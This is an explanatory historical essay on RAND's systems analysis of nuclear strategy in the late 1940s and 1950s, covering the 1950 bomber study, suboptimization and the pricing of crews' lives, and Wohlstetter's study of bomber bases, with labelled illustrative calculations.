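# RAND systems analysis and nuclear strategy: when formal analysis changed strategic views, and when it failed

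## RAND and the problem of planning for a war with no precedent

The RAND Corporation is an American research organization that grew out of a project the Army Air Forces set up at the end of the Second World War. In the late 1940s and the 1950s, its staff developed systems analysis, a way of comparing whole alternatives (weapons together with their bases, supply, defenses and tactics) by their cost and how well they would meet a stated objective, given an uncertain future. Their most pressing subject was how the United States should prepare for a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Nobody had ever fought such a war, so the analysts had no loss rates from past cases and no record of earlier forecasts to check new ones against. Some studies changed how American officials thought about nuclear forces. Others misled them or settled nothing, and by the late 1960s the method had bitter critics.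 Anyone estimating the risk of a disaster that has never happened, such as a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, lacks the same kinds of evidence.

### From Project RAND to the RAND Corporation

As the war ended, several officers and industrialists wanted to keep civilian scientists working on military problems in peacetime. They included General Henry "Hap" Arnold of the Army Air Forces, Edward Bowles of MIT, and Donald Douglas and Franklin Collbohm of the Douglas Aircraft Company, according to RAND's anniversary essay collection *Project AIR FORCE* (1996). The Air Forces contracted with Douglas for Project RAND, short for "research and development". *RAND Corporation*, a web page by the operations research society INFORMS, dates the start to December 1945; RAND's *Our History* gives 1946. The first assignment was to design an earth satellite, with a three-week deadline. The report appeared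 in May 1946, eleven years before Sputnik.

In February 1948 the Air Force chief of staff approved RAND's separation from Douglas, and on May 14 it became an independent nonprofit corporation. The Ford Foundation made an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. The Air Force remained the sponsor, gave the analysts access to its plans and intelligence, and let them choose their own subjects as far as possible. RAND's own account, its anniversary volume, is favorable, but Carl Builder, a defense analyst who contributed to it, admits that people with radical ideas first had to get past skeptical colleagues and a management nervous about its client.

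The staff was an odd mixture for a military planning office, with mathematicians, physicists, aerodynamicists, engineers, psychologists and, from 1948, a department of economists. James Digby, who worked at RAND for forty years, recalls in the RAND essays that most of his colleagues knew little about formal air strategy. One of them, Ed Paxson, had the library order the works of Sun Tzu. The economists habitually counted the whole cost of a choice, which engineers and officers often did not. They included in a bomber's price the bases, tankers, crews and maintenance it would need over its life.

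### From operations research to systems analysis

RAND's analysts inherited their approach from operations research, the wartime study of how best to use existing equipment. The field began with British air defense, and the Royal Air Force's official history dates the first research section, at Stanmore, to August and September 1939. The physicist Philip Morse and the chemist George Kimball, who had both worked in the US Navy's group, explained in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951) that such research was possible because military operations repeat themselves, and whatever repeats can be measured.

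The hunt for German submarines shows how this worked. The US Navy had set its aircraft depth charges to explode 75 feet down. According to HistoryNet, it had based this depth on the average distance at which a submarine spotted the plane and how far it could dive before the plane arrived. Morse's colleagues used probability theory to recommend a different setting, and results improved by a factor of two with no new equipment. In Britain, the physicist Patrick Blackett wanted to know why submarines so often dived before patrol planes saw them. The planes, mostly converted night bombers, had black undersides that stood out against an overcast Atlantic sky. After a few experiments, crews repainted them white, and HistoryNet reports that sightings and sinkings rose sharply. In both cases the analysts had a theory about an ongoing operation, someone with authority tried the change, and the next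 patrol reports would have shown if they were wrong.

Paxson coined the name "systems analysis" for RAND's first large study of an air campaign against the Soviet Union, which was broader than wartime operations research and which the Air Force rejected in 1950. The physicist Herman Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann later wrote in *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957) that systems analysis is to operations research about what strategy is to tactics. The wartime analyst knew the equipment, the objective and, roughly, the enemy. The systems analyst was designing a force for five, ten or even fifteen years ahead, and had to decide under what conditions the country would use it and for what. Kahn and Mann observed that almost any honest and technically competent person could produce useful results during the war, but that such people often did badly on the broader problems.

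Part of the reason is arithmetic. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955), Charles Hitch, who led RAND's economists, compared a wartime problem with one in which many more factors vary. A wartime analyst choosing a formation for bombers over Germany took the aircraft, their number, the bombs, the targets and the defenses as fixed, and had perhaps two to sixteen cases to compare. If ten such factors vary and each can take two values, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations; with four values each, there are 4^10, more than a million. Someone has to gather data on all of them, so the analyst leaves most factors out, chiefly by judgment. Hitch thought that most failed systems analyses went wrong at this step, because they excluded something critical or obscured the decision with calculations that did not matter.

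The other reason is that analysts could no longer rely on results to correct their mistakes. They could learn within weeks that they had misjudged a depth setting, but a mistake made in 1950 about Soviet air defenses in 1960 would take ten years to check, and a mistake about the course of a nuclear war might never be discovered because the war might never happen.

Kahn and Mann called the result of such a study "considered opinion", which they placed between intuitive judgment and scientific fact. Its reasoning is explicit and usually quantitative, so a reader can follow it and disagree at a particular step. But they warned that at worst it can be "an extensive and misleading rationalization of a prejudged position".

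### The steps of a study

Hitch listed five elements common to operations research and systems analysis: an objective, alternative ways of reaching it, the cost of each, a model connecting them, and a criterion for ranking the alternatives. RAND's air defense work provides a small example. The objective was to shoot down Soviet bombers. The Air Defense Command estimated that certain American interceptors, as armed, each had a 50 percent chance of killing a bomber they intercepted. Experienced officers were content with this because it was far better than anything in the last war. The alternative was to carry more armament.

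RAND's analysts calculated the cost of the whole system and found that getting an interceptor into position to fire was so expensive that even lavish spending on armament hardly changed the total. In their model, a heavier load of armament raised the kill probability per pass by nearly 50 percent, while its extra weight reduced performance by about 5 percent. After one massive atomic strike, there would be no later raids in which to wear the attacker down, so the sensible criterion was kills during that strike. By that measure, economizing on armament was nonsense. Hitch conceded that some officers had surely seen this without doing any calculations, but the doctrine did not change until RAND presented the analysis.

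Sensitivity testing matters more the less one knows. In a sensitivity test, the analyst reruns the calculation with a different assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. In *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis* (1966), Gene Fisher, a RAND cost analyst, counted this among the main contributions of systems analysis. He thought true optimization extremely difficult for long-range military decisions, but held that an analyst could still show which assumptions the result depended on. Hitch had given the arithmetic behind this. If a plan rests on ten independent best guesses, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. A planner who works out only that one future has ignored more than 99 percent of the possibilities. The analyst instead hopes to find a robust ranking, an ordering of the options that stays the same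 across the plausible range of the unknowns.

### Strategic Air Command and the choice of a criterion

The bombers in most of these studies belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers and later its land-based missiles. Around 1950, many SAC aircraft could not reach targets deep in the Soviet Union from American soil without help, and the early jet bombers had short ranges. SAC therefore counted on overseas bases, which put its planes closer to their targets but also closer to Soviet bombers. Builder writes that Air Force planners assumed, mostly without saying so, that they would have enough warning to launch their bombers before a Soviet attack arrived. In effect, they were planning a first strike, the attack that opens a nuclear war. A second strike is the retaliation that the attacked side can still deliver. Counting each side's bombers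 does not measure this ability to retaliate, and Albert Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases later focused on the difference.

In a hypothetical example, the Air Force has a billion dollars to spend on one of two forces. Force A has medium bombers based overseas, while Force B has more expensive long-range bombers based in the United States. Every two bombers that take off destroy one target, whatever the circumstances, but a surprise attack catches far more of Force A than of Force B on the ground.

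| | Force A (overseas) | Force B (at home) |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers for $1 billion | 200 | 120 |
| Targets destroyed in a first strike | 100 | 60 |
| Share of bombers lost to a surprise attack | 80% | 30% |
| Bombers surviving | 40 | 84 |
| Targets destroyed in a second strike | 20 | 42 |

Judged by targets destroyed per dollar, Force A is better in a first strike, by 100 to 60, but Force B is better in a second strike, by 42 to 20. The aircraft and the budget are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on which strike the analyst uses as the criterion. In a sensitivity test that holds Force B's losses at 30 percent, Force A does better in retaliation only if it loses less than 58 percent of its bombers on the ground. If every reasonable estimate of Force A's losses lies between 65 and 90 percent, the second-strike ranking is robust and does not depend on the exact figure.

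The test does not determine which criterion to use. An analyst could average over the two cases. Let p be the probability, if war comes, that the American bombers take off first. Force A then destroys 100p + 20(1 − p) targets on average and Force B destroys 60p + 42(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 0.35, so the choice depends on a number that nobody could measure. Hitch also had a deeper objection. Averages suit a game against nature, but the Soviet Union could study the American force and choose when to attack. The cautious alternative is to choose the force whose worst result is least bad, here Force B. Hitch thought that too conservative against an enemy who makes mistakes. He concluded that there was no satisfactory general answer, and that an analyst did better to invent a third option that performed decently in both cases, or to work out what insurance against the bad case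 would cost.

Wartime analysts had also met the criterion problem, in an easier form. Morse and Kimball explain that the right measure of convoy losses was the percentage of all crossing ships that were sunk. The number sunk per attack was about the same for large and small convoys, which hid the advantage of large ones. If an attack sinks three ships in either case, a convoy of 30 loses a tenth of its ships and a convoy of 60 only a twentieth. The authority that controlled the convoys could then try larger ones and count the losses, whereas RAND could not try out a second strike. Hitch wrote that working with a bad criterion "is equivalent to answering the wrong question", and that after eight years of wrestling with criteria RAND had learned several to avoid and few to recommend.

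### What the analysts knew around 1950

Some inputs to a study of nuclear war were well established. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, together with the American tests, had shown how far the blast and heat from a weapon of known power would do damage. Engineers could calculate an aircraft's range, speed and altitude and check the figures in flight. Analysts could measure the distance from a base to a target on a map. But the two bombings had each struck a single city in a country that could still send help from outside, so they gave little evidence about the effects of hundreds of explosions in a few days. It was also unknown in 1950 whether a hydrogen bomb would work, and Hitch noted that this uncertainty had a profound influence on the structure of many studies.

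The analysts knew much less about the Soviet Union. RAND's Soviet specialists had "virtually no means of direct observation or measurement", according to the RAND essay on their field. They relied on émigrés, translated military writings and meager economic statistics. Satellite photographs of Soviet territory became available only in the 1960s. Somebody at least knew the number and location of Soviet bombers in 1950, but what Soviet leaders would do in a crisis some years later had not yet been determined. Hitch suspected that the enemy himself probably did not know how he would act in 1960.

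Analysts also knew little about how people would behave under nuclear attack. RAND's social scientists studied the effects of war on morale, but their evidence came overwhelmingly from conventional bombing. Nobody had seen a government try to function, or a population try to feed itself, after a large nuclear attack. The chance of war was even harder to estimate. Hitch asked whether there would be war, cold war or peace, against whom and alongside which allies, and whether those allies would lend their bases, but he had no data to answer these questions. He considered the chance fluctuations that statisticians handle well to be the analyst's least serious problem. Elaborate methods for dealing with them were likely to be "an expensive frill" when the central values were themselves guesses.

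Hitch defended calculation by arguing that the difficulties he had listed were part of the problem itself and would trouble a general relying on instinct just as much. People rightly trust experts' intuition in their own fields, but a study of nuclear war drew on several technologies, military operations, economics and politics, and nobody was expert in all of them. His own evidence was mixed. On election night in 1952, the UNIVAC computer correctly predicted the result from early returns, but the experts disbelieved the prediction and suppressed it. Two years later, the computer was badly wrong and the experts did reasonably well. In both years the vote count showed within days which forecast was right, but there was no comparable test for plans for nuclear war. Hitch admitted that, judged by results, the case for analysis on problems this broad was "comparatively unproved".

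## The 1950 bomber study that the Air Force rejected

In RAND's first large systems analysis, a study of strategic bombing, Edwin Paxson tried to calculate the best future bomber force. He had earlier worked with John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, on a model of a duel between a submarine and a destroyer. The economist Spencer Banzhaf writes in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL), Part II* (2020) that they scored the duel in tons of shipping saved or lost. A bombing campaign has no such obvious unit. Warren Weaver, a member of RAND's board, had set up a section on "military worth" to look for one. He hoped for numerical indices that would allow any gadget, tactic or strategy to be compared with its alternatives.

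*The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes a meeting in December 1946 at which the Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks argued for staying close to hard data, such as the physical effects of weapons and the numbers available, because reliable results would be harder to get the further an analysis moved from them. RAND's Olaf Helmer wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty, and the group settled on a position closer to his. A year later John Williams, who led RAND's mathematicians, wrote that wartime successes in analyzing isolated parts of warfare justified trying to analyze the whole.

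### More than 400,000 combinations

Paxson's team got its chance in 1949, when the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike. The Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb, years before the American military expected it. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995), an official history, describes how the Air Force decided at the end of 1947 to build an atomic striking force and then had to do so on a tight budget. This made it natural to look for the most damage per dollar.

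The team looked for the mix of bombers and bombs that would do the most damage to Soviet targets, given a fixed budget for buying, operating and maintaining the force and a fixed stock of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Banzhaf reports that the team ran hundreds of equations for more than 400,000 combinations. Each run included variables for fighters, supply, procurement and bases, as well as simulated encounters with Soviet defenses, which the team had first worked out in a special room for modeling air combat. Fisher and Walker recall in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation* that the work needed more computing power than any machine then offered, which helped push RAND to build its own computer.

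In 1950 the team recommended attacking with a large fleet of cheap propeller planes. Many would carry no nuclear weapon and would serve as decoys to overwhelm the Soviet defenses. Losses would be high, but enough bombs would get through. Hounshell describes the aircraft as mass-produced bombers of the Second World War type.

Propellers were a reasonable choice at the time because early jet bombers had short ranges. In *Range Performance of Bombers*, a paper from the government's aeronautical research agency, Cline calculated how far bombers of 140,000 to 300,000 pounds could fly with turbine engines driving propellers. The combination of old-fashioned planes and heavy losses angered the Air Force.

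### Why the cheap planes won

The team measured the damage done in a single strike and the cost in dollars, so a plane that returned scored no better than one that did not. The team gave the crews' lives no weight, seemingly because it had no way to quantify them.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the United States has 50 bombs and $1 billion to spend on aircraft. Soviet defenses can shoot down at most 200 slow propeller planes or 60 fast jets in one raid, and they cannot tell which planes carry bombs.

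| | Propeller planes | Jets |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each aircraft | $2 million | $10 million |
| Aircraft for $1 billion | 500 | 100 |
| Aircraft carrying a bomb | 50 | 50 |
| Aircraft shot down | 200 | 60 |
| Bombs that arrive, on average | 30 | 20 |
| Crew in each aircraft | 10 | 3 |
| Crew lost | 2,000 | 180 |

The defenders shoot down 40 percent of the propeller planes and 60 percent of the jets. The jet is much harder to hit but still does worse, because five propeller planes cost the same as one jet and the defenses can engage only a limited number of targets.

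Assuming everyone aboard a downed plane dies, the propeller raid kills 1,820 more Americans than the jet raid. If the country spent $1.5 billion on 150 jets, the defenders would again shoot down 60, or 40 percent, and 30 bombs would arrive. The extra $500 million would save 1,820 lives, at about $275,000 each. A planner should buy the jets only if willing to pay that much to save a life. An analyst who gives crews' lives no value would choose the propeller planes without considering this tradeoff.

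The large number of decoys is partly a result of the limit on fissile material. With only 50 bombs to carry, 450 of the 500 propeller planes fly without one. Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist, objected to this limit in a 1950 internal memorandum. The stock might be fixed for a war next year, but the country could acquire more with money and time, so a study of a future force should have treated fissile material as one more thing to buy. If an additional bomb costs $5 million in the example, the best use of the same billion dollars is about 350 propeller planes and 60 more bombs. On average 47 bombs arrive instead of 30, and the number of decoys falls from 450 to 240, so the limit accounts for nearly half of the decoys in this example. It does not account for the choice of aircraft, because the best jet force delivers only about 24 bombs even when the budget can also buy more bombs.

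Historians disagree about how the study accounted for the supply of fissile material. Hounshell writes that it totally ignored the small size of the American stock, while Banzhaf says the team treated the stock as a fixed limit. Both draw on David Jardini's dissertation about RAND. Hirshleifer complained about the limit at the time, which supports Banzhaf's version.

### What the Air Force got right

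The study enraged the many senior Air Force officers who were former pilots. They rightly objected that it left out the loss of crews. This omission biased the study toward planes that the enemy would shoot down in large numbers. Even a planner who did not care about the deaths would have to train replacements and worry about morale.

The assumption of a single strike was also a weakness, and RAND dropped it in its next bomber study. But correcting it might not have strengthened the case for jets. In the example above, 300 propeller planes and only 40 jets are left after the first raid, so the officers could have been right about the method but wrong about which plane to buy.

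The preference for jets was the weakest part of their case. According to Hounshell, the pilots wanted RAND to prescribe a bomber that far outperformed existing aircraft. Speed is worth its price if it gets more bombs to their targets, brings more crews home or keeps a bomber useful for longer against improving defenses. An analyst can test those arguments, but not a desire for the most advanced aircraft for its own sake. RAND's contract called for "independent objective analyses", which surely included questioning such preferences.

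RAND retreated quickly because its first major study could easily have been its last. Edward Quade, Paxson's assistant, led a hurried follow-up. His team considered only which type of bomber to buy, allowed for several strikes and took the Air Force's own attack plan as given. Taking the plan as given is harder to defend than the other changes, because it made the study more acceptable to the Air Force by removing the plan from scrutiny.

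Edward Barlow was meanwhile preparing RAND's second large systems analysis, on air defense. His first draft of the proposal had 100 pages, full of mathematics, but it assumed a single Soviet strike and left out submarines. After the Air Force's reaction to Paxson's bomber study, the proposal shrank to 16 pages. RAND's anniversary essays praise the finished study for working out the consequences of a range of assumptions and for designing weapons like those the services later deployed. Hounshell counts it as another failure because it did not produce a workable method for analyzing air warfare as a whole.

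RAND then gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower problems, such as where to base bombers, which Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues studied in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954). Paxson's project still produced some useful mathematics. According to Fisher and Walker, Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for solving problems that involve a sequence of decisions, partly to analyze components such as decoys within a larger campaign.

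### Suboptimization and the price of a crew

RAND's economists saw the failure as an economics problem. A firm can maximize its profit because its sales and inputs are both priced in dollars. Hirshleifer pointed out that the bombing study lacked prices on both sides, since nobody knew what a unit of damage to the Soviet Union was worth or whether to count the cost in dollars, crews or planes.

Hirshleifer proposed that planners value each man lost at the most the country would sacrifice to save him, "cold-blooded as it may sound". If training a replacement costs $10,000 but the country would rather lose $15,000 in equipment than lose the man, his life is worth more than the training cost. At $15,000 a man, the propeller planes in the example would still be the better choice by a wide margin. Putting a dollar value on the crews would have made the trade-off between lives and money explicit,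 but it might not have changed the recommendation.

In 1951 six RAND economists, including Armen Alchian, Hirshleifer and Charles Hitch, agreed that some exchange ratio between lives and dollars must exist in principle, but thought any prediction of it would be very uncertain. In the short term they preferred suboptimization, which means solving one part of a problem while holding the rest fixed. An analyst could fix the number of acceptable crew losses, find the cheapest force that did the job, and then repeat the calculation for other numbers. This would produce a list of efficient combinations, from which saving more lives would always require spending more money. In their example, 500 propeller planes with 2,000 men lost and 150 jets with 180 men lost might both make the list. The Air Force or the Joint Chiefs of Staff would choose between them.

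Suboptimization became a main theme of Hitch's work over the next decade. It is hard to avoid because nobody can analyze everything at once, but the best solution for a part can make the whole worse. Paxson's team had suboptimized when it fixed the stock of fissile material. With 50 bombs, the best fleet included 450 decoys, but it delivered 17 fewer bombs than the same money could have delivered if the team had been free to buy more bombs. Analysts risk the same problem when they choose a criterion for a part without asking what the part is for. Minimizing the price of each bomber, for example, may produce a very expensive force if half the planes fail to return.

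RAND's economists disagreed about how far to go in setting prices. In their 1960 book *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, Roland McKean and Hitch considered several ways of valuing a life, including court awards, lost income and past government decisions. They concluded that each might help with a particular problem but none was valid in general. They advised analysts to show decision makers the trade-off and leave the choice to them. The 1951 paper had argued that a bare list of efficient combinations gives the weakest possible ranking, and that any choice from the list implies a price, so designers should try to learn that price early. Both positions are reasonable, but McKean and Hitch's is safer when the analyst has no good evidence about what the decision maker would pay.

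### The literature on pitfalls

RAND's analysts also began to teach others how studies go wrong. Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann listed common pitfalls, and RAND ran a five-day course on analysis for officers and civilian officials in 1955 and again in 1959. In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis*, Quade distinguished errors caused by the problem, such as a poor measure of effectiveness or a factor that is hard to measure, from errors caused by the analyst, such as bias or misunderstanding his own role.

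Analysts often make the mistake of leaving out factors that have not been quantified. Barlow called this one of the great dangers of systems analysis in 1950, soon after Paxson's team had left crew losses out of its calculation. The omission had the same effect as setting the value of those losses at zero.

An analyst can also mistake comparing many alternatives for treating uncertainty thoroughly. Paxson's team compared more than 400,000 combinations, but it judged them all by the damage from one strike and gave no weight to crew losses. Adding more combinations would not have tested either assumption. A much smaller comparison that assumed two strikes, or gave some weight to each man lost, would have been more informative.

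A related mistake is to care more about the model than the question. *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959), a two-page RAND paper, says that formulating the problem is crucial and that a good analysis creates alternatives as well as eliminating them. Buying more fissile material could never have emerged as an option from Paxson's equations, because the team had ruled it out before the computing began. Barlow's first proposal had a similar defect because it left out submarines, an omission that no amount of mathematics could make up for.

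The analyst's role is harder to get right, because somebody has to make the value judgments. Paxson's team decided how many crewmen a destroyed target was worth, probably without realizing it was making a decision, but that choice belonged to the people who would give the orders. Quade's follow-up erred somewhat in the other direction by accepting the client's attack plan.

Kahn later returned to the subject with Anthony Wiener in *Ways To Go Wrong*, which puts "Criteria too Narrow" first among ten pitfalls in social decisions. One cause it gives is that decision makers are not used to considering criteria that have only recently become relevant. The bombing study fits this description well. The Air Force had asked for a study of a first strike, so the team judged the bombers by that alone, although the Soviet Union had the bomb by then and a second strike mattered too.

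## The study of bomber bases, 1951 to 1954

In 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked RAND for advice on choosing overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, studied the question with Fred Hoffman, R. J. Lutz and Henry Rowen. The choice at first seemed to be about cost, since bases near the Soviet Union saved fuel and tankers while bases in the United States were cheaper to supply. By April 1954, when RAND published the team's report as R-266, the main question had become how many bombers could still take off after a Soviet attack.

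### From the cost of a sortie to survival

At first the team compared bases mainly by cost per sortie, a sortie being one flight by one bomber. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) took the four-year cost of buying, operating and defending a wing of bombers and its tankers. They divided this cost by the number of bombers, then by the number of sorties each bomber could fly in a month.

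Overseas bases looked far better by this measure. A sortie against Soviet industry cost more than ten times as much from the United States as from the best overseas bases. The calculation assumed that bombers flying from home would be B-52s, which cost about twice as much as the B-47s that could fly from overseas. The B-52s also needed an average of 1.5 refuelings in the air, while the overseas bombers needed none. Each home-based bomber and its tankers therefore cost more than four times as much as an overseas bomber. It could also fly only 37 percent as many sorties, which multiplied the difference in cost per sortie by another 2.7. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had made a similar argument to the Senate. He said that if planes had to refuel two or three times in the air, they would fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20, and the Air Force would have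 to be five or six times as large.

Most of this gap came from refueling in the air. A bomber could instead fly from the United States, land at an overseas base for fuel and return home after its mission. Wohlstetter and Rowen roughly estimated that, with B-47s in both cases, such a sortie would cost two and a half times as much as one by a bomber based overseas. If it did not matter how quickly the bombers could attack again, they found that the two methods cost about the same and saw "no clear economic grounds for choice".

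They also thought their estimates of how vulnerable the bases were too uncertain to settle the matter. This was a serious gap because cost per sortie left out losses, so a bomber destroyed by Soviet bombs on its first day overseas counted as if it had flown a full schedule of missions.

For their final report, the analysts used a different criterion, the cost of destroying most of a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets within two months while the Soviet Union was bombing SAC's bases. They also calculated how many targets each base system could destroy on a fixed budget. Each plan had to give crews a minimum chance of survival, which the 1950 bomber study had not required.

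### The force planned for 1956

Wohlstetter and colleagues started from the force the Air Force planned to have in 1956. Its core was about 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions. The B-47 was a medium jet bomber with a combat radius of 1,750 nautical miles, so it could fly that far, drop an atomic bomb and return without refueling. The plan also included about 300 B-36 heavy bombers, a wing of new B-52s and 720 KC-97 tankers.

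In peacetime, about three-quarters of the medium bombers would stay at some 30 bases in the United States, while the rest took turns at bases abroad. The American bases were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets by the routes the bombers were likely to fly, so nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers would move overseas once war began. The wartime overseas network had about 70 bases according to the report's summary and 82 according to a later chapter, which also says that the plans changed from time to time. About half were operating bases, where bombers would stay between strikes, and the rest were staging bases, where they would stop on the way to or from a target.

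The analysts called the plan ingenious. The Air Force had developed it when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs, and it suited that period, but it would be much riskier by 1956. Soviet light bombers could reach a third of the overseas operating bases, and medium bombers could reach all of them. About five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. The Air Force planned to spend over $3 billion on fighters and antiaircraft guns, mainly to protect these bases, but much less on shelters and dispersal. At home, it parked aircraft close together to save on construction, and put buildings near the point where a bomb would destroy the most aircraft.

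### Four distances and four base systems

Moving a base changes its distance from the targets, from good places to enter Soviet air defenses, from supplies in the United States, and from the airfields that Soviet bombers would use to attack it. The analysts tried to estimate how these four distances together would affect the cost of a bombing campaign.

The distance to a good entry point mattered because the Soviet Union was expected to have many more fighters that could fight by day than by night. In summer, bombers taking the short route over the Arctic would spend much of their flight over Soviet territory in daylight, while those coming from the south could cross it in the dark. Bombers that could come from several directions would also force the Soviet Union to spread out its fighters instead of concentrating them in the north.

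Keeping a wing at an overseas base cost over 50 percent more than keeping it in the United States, but among overseas bases, even several thousand extra miles of supply distance raised the cost only moderately. Local conditions could matter more, since construction in the Arctic could cost five times as much as elsewhere.

The team compared four ways of using the same bombers:

- **Advanced overseas bases.** The bombers operate from bases close to the Soviet Union, which the analysts gave better defenses than the Air Force had planned.
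- **Intermediate overseas bases.** The bombers operate from bases farther back, such as Newfoundland and Labrador, and use tankers to cover the extra distance.
- **Air refueling.** The bombers operate from the United States and refuel only from tankers.
- **Ground refueling.** The bombers operate from the United States, land briefly at overseas bases for fuel, and go home between strikes. A small tanker force helps them reach the more distant targets.

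All four systems kept the bombers in the United States in peacetime, and the analysts assumed the same improvements to the bases there for all four.

### The price of range

A tanker uses fuel to reach the bomber and return, so each additional tanker adds less range than the one before. A B-47 system with a radius of 3,600 nautical miles would cost three times as much as one with the unrefueled radius of 1,750 miles. At 4,200 miles it would cost five times as much, and at 5,200 miles ten times. These figures left out the bombers that would turn back or be lost because they failed to meet their tankers. A medium bomber built to fly such distances without refueling would have been huge, expensive and easier to shoot down.

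Refueling on the ground was much cheaper. Buying, equipping and supporting an overseas refueling base would add about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing based in the United States, not counting the cost of defending the base and repairing damage.

The analysts then compared the cost of a whole summer campaign to destroy 80 percent of a Soviet industrial target system. The campaign cost 3.2 times as much with air refueling as with ground refueling, and extending the bombers' range alone cost about six times as much. The air-refueled force also lost more bombers. Because tankers were so expensive, the cheapest air-refueled plan included fewer of them and sent the bombers in smaller raids, so Soviet defenses could shoot down a larger share of each raid.

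The analysts made assumptions that were quite favorable to air refueling. They assumed that hundreds of bombers and tankers could find each other repeatedly, and they did not include the cost of failed meetings. They therefore probably did not overstate the cost of refueling by much, at least with the aircraft they were considering. But if the cost of range had been the only consideration, the best plan would have been to base the bombers as close to the Soviet Union as possible.

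### Near the target and near the attacker

Bases that close were exposed to Soviet attack, and the analysts found that a small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of the bombers at the planned overseas bases. The many aircraft were concentrated on a few bases, and a Soviet bomber that got through the defenses did not have to bomb accurately. One calculation used a 40-kiloton bomb, equivalent to 40,000 tons of TNT, and a circular error probable (CEP) of 4,000 feet, meaning that half of the bombs would fall within 4,000 feet of the aim point. Even with that inaccuracy, the bomb would destroy or seriously damage between 80 percent and almost all of the exposed aircraft, buildings, supplies and people on most bases.

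The bases in the United States were not safe either. If the Soviet Union committed 120 bombs to a single mass attack from high altitude, it could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers there. With adequate warning, SAC could fly most of its aircraft away and keep the loss below 20 percent. Soviet TU-4 bombers could reach these bases only by flying a one-way mission or refueling, but the analysts thought it unsafe to assume that the Soviet Union would be unwilling to do this.

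The two results made the American bases much more attractive. Aircraft in the interior of the United States were behind a deep network of radar stations and fighters, which gave them time to leave. Aircraft overseas generally had too little warning, and the Soviet Union could wear them out with frequent feints.

Moving the overseas bases part of the way back proved to be a bad compromise. With only 30 Soviet bombs directed at SAC, a campaign from intermediate bases in North America cost $50.5 billion, compared with $28.4 billion from advanced overseas bases and $36 billion with air refueling from the United States. The intermediate bases needed many tankers but were still outside the radar network. Soviet bombers would make fewer flights over the longer distance, but this gave the bases little protection because one atomic bomb could wreck a base.

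The better compromise was to separate the bombers from their fuel. Parked bombers are valuable and easily damaged, whereas fuel can be stored in dispersed underground tanks. In the ground-refueling system, bombers would stop at refueling bases near enemy territory at irregular intervals, for only two or three hours each time. Fresh crews could take over so that the aircraft did not have to wait for the old crews to rest. Soviet planners would know where the bases were, but an attack would rarely catch many bombers there.

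The analysts also tested whether the Soviet Union could bomb the refueling bases to prevent SAC from using them. They assumed a network of 60 refueling bases, about twice as many as the traffic required, and estimated that protecting each one would cost about $10 million. A B-47 could take off in an emergency with 6,000 feet of runway, so a crater at one end would not necessarily put a base out of action. To be 80 percent confident of knocking out 35 of the 60 bases, the Soviet Union would need about 300 bombs, each able to destroy pavement within 1,000 feet. A five-megaton weapon would have that radius with a precise surface burst. This calculation assumed much more accurate bombing than the earlier example, with a CEP of 1,500 feet.

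Radioactive contamination would cause delays but would not necessarily close a base for long. In a severe case, people who had sheltered from the initial radiation could return after 45 hours for the two hours it took to refuel a wing, without exceeding the dose limit of 100 roentgens. That limit was very high by workplace standards, and the calculation depended on shelters that still needed better shielding.

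### Why an empty base is a better defense

Wohlstetter and colleagues distinguished between defenses that tried to protect bombers on the base and those that made sure the bombers were somewhere else. An enemy could overcome the first kind by building twice as many bombs if the United States built twice as many bases, or by using more powerful bombs if it spread the aircraft out within each base.

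Suppose that 900 bombers are spread evenly over 30 bases and that one bomb destroys every aircraft at a base. An enemy with 30 bombs can destroy the whole force. If the United States builds another 30 bases and spreads the bombers evenly over all 60, 450 survive an attack with 30 bombs, but an enemy with 60 bombs can again destroy them all. If 85 percent of the bombers can instead leave the original bases before the attack, 135 are lost, whether the enemy has 30, 60 or 120 bombs. In this example, the extra bases help only until the enemy has enough bombs to hit them all, but evacuation still helps as the stockpile grows.

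The analysts found the same pattern when they varied the size of the attack. Dividing the bombers among more bases was worth the cost against 30 Soviet bombs but gave very little protection against 120. Better defenses at the overseas bases were worthwhile, though their value depended heavily on the size of the Soviet attack. They raised the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought by 30 percent but reduced the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 percent.

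### Getting the bombers away in time

Evacuation required more warning than SAC had. Eighteen of its 30 American bases were close to a coast or the Canadian border and would have less than two hours' notice, in some cases less than one. Some southern bases had almost no radar coverage against planes approaching at low altitude. SAC already had an evacuation plan, but it took too long to start.

An appendix to the report estimates how long a warning would take to pass through the chain of command. Radar operators often saw aircraft they could not identify, so the Air Defense Command watched for an unusual number of them. If many Soviet bombers crossed the radar line at once during working hours, the command's headquarters would need about 10 to 15 minutes to collect the reports, and a commander would need perhaps five more to decide that the aircraft were hostile. SAC's headquarters would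 then take about 10 minutes to decide which units should leave and whether they should take equipment for an attack. The total was about 30 minutes, even under assumptions the analysts considered optimistic. At night or on a weekend, when someone might have to summon the commanders, it could be 60 minutes or more.

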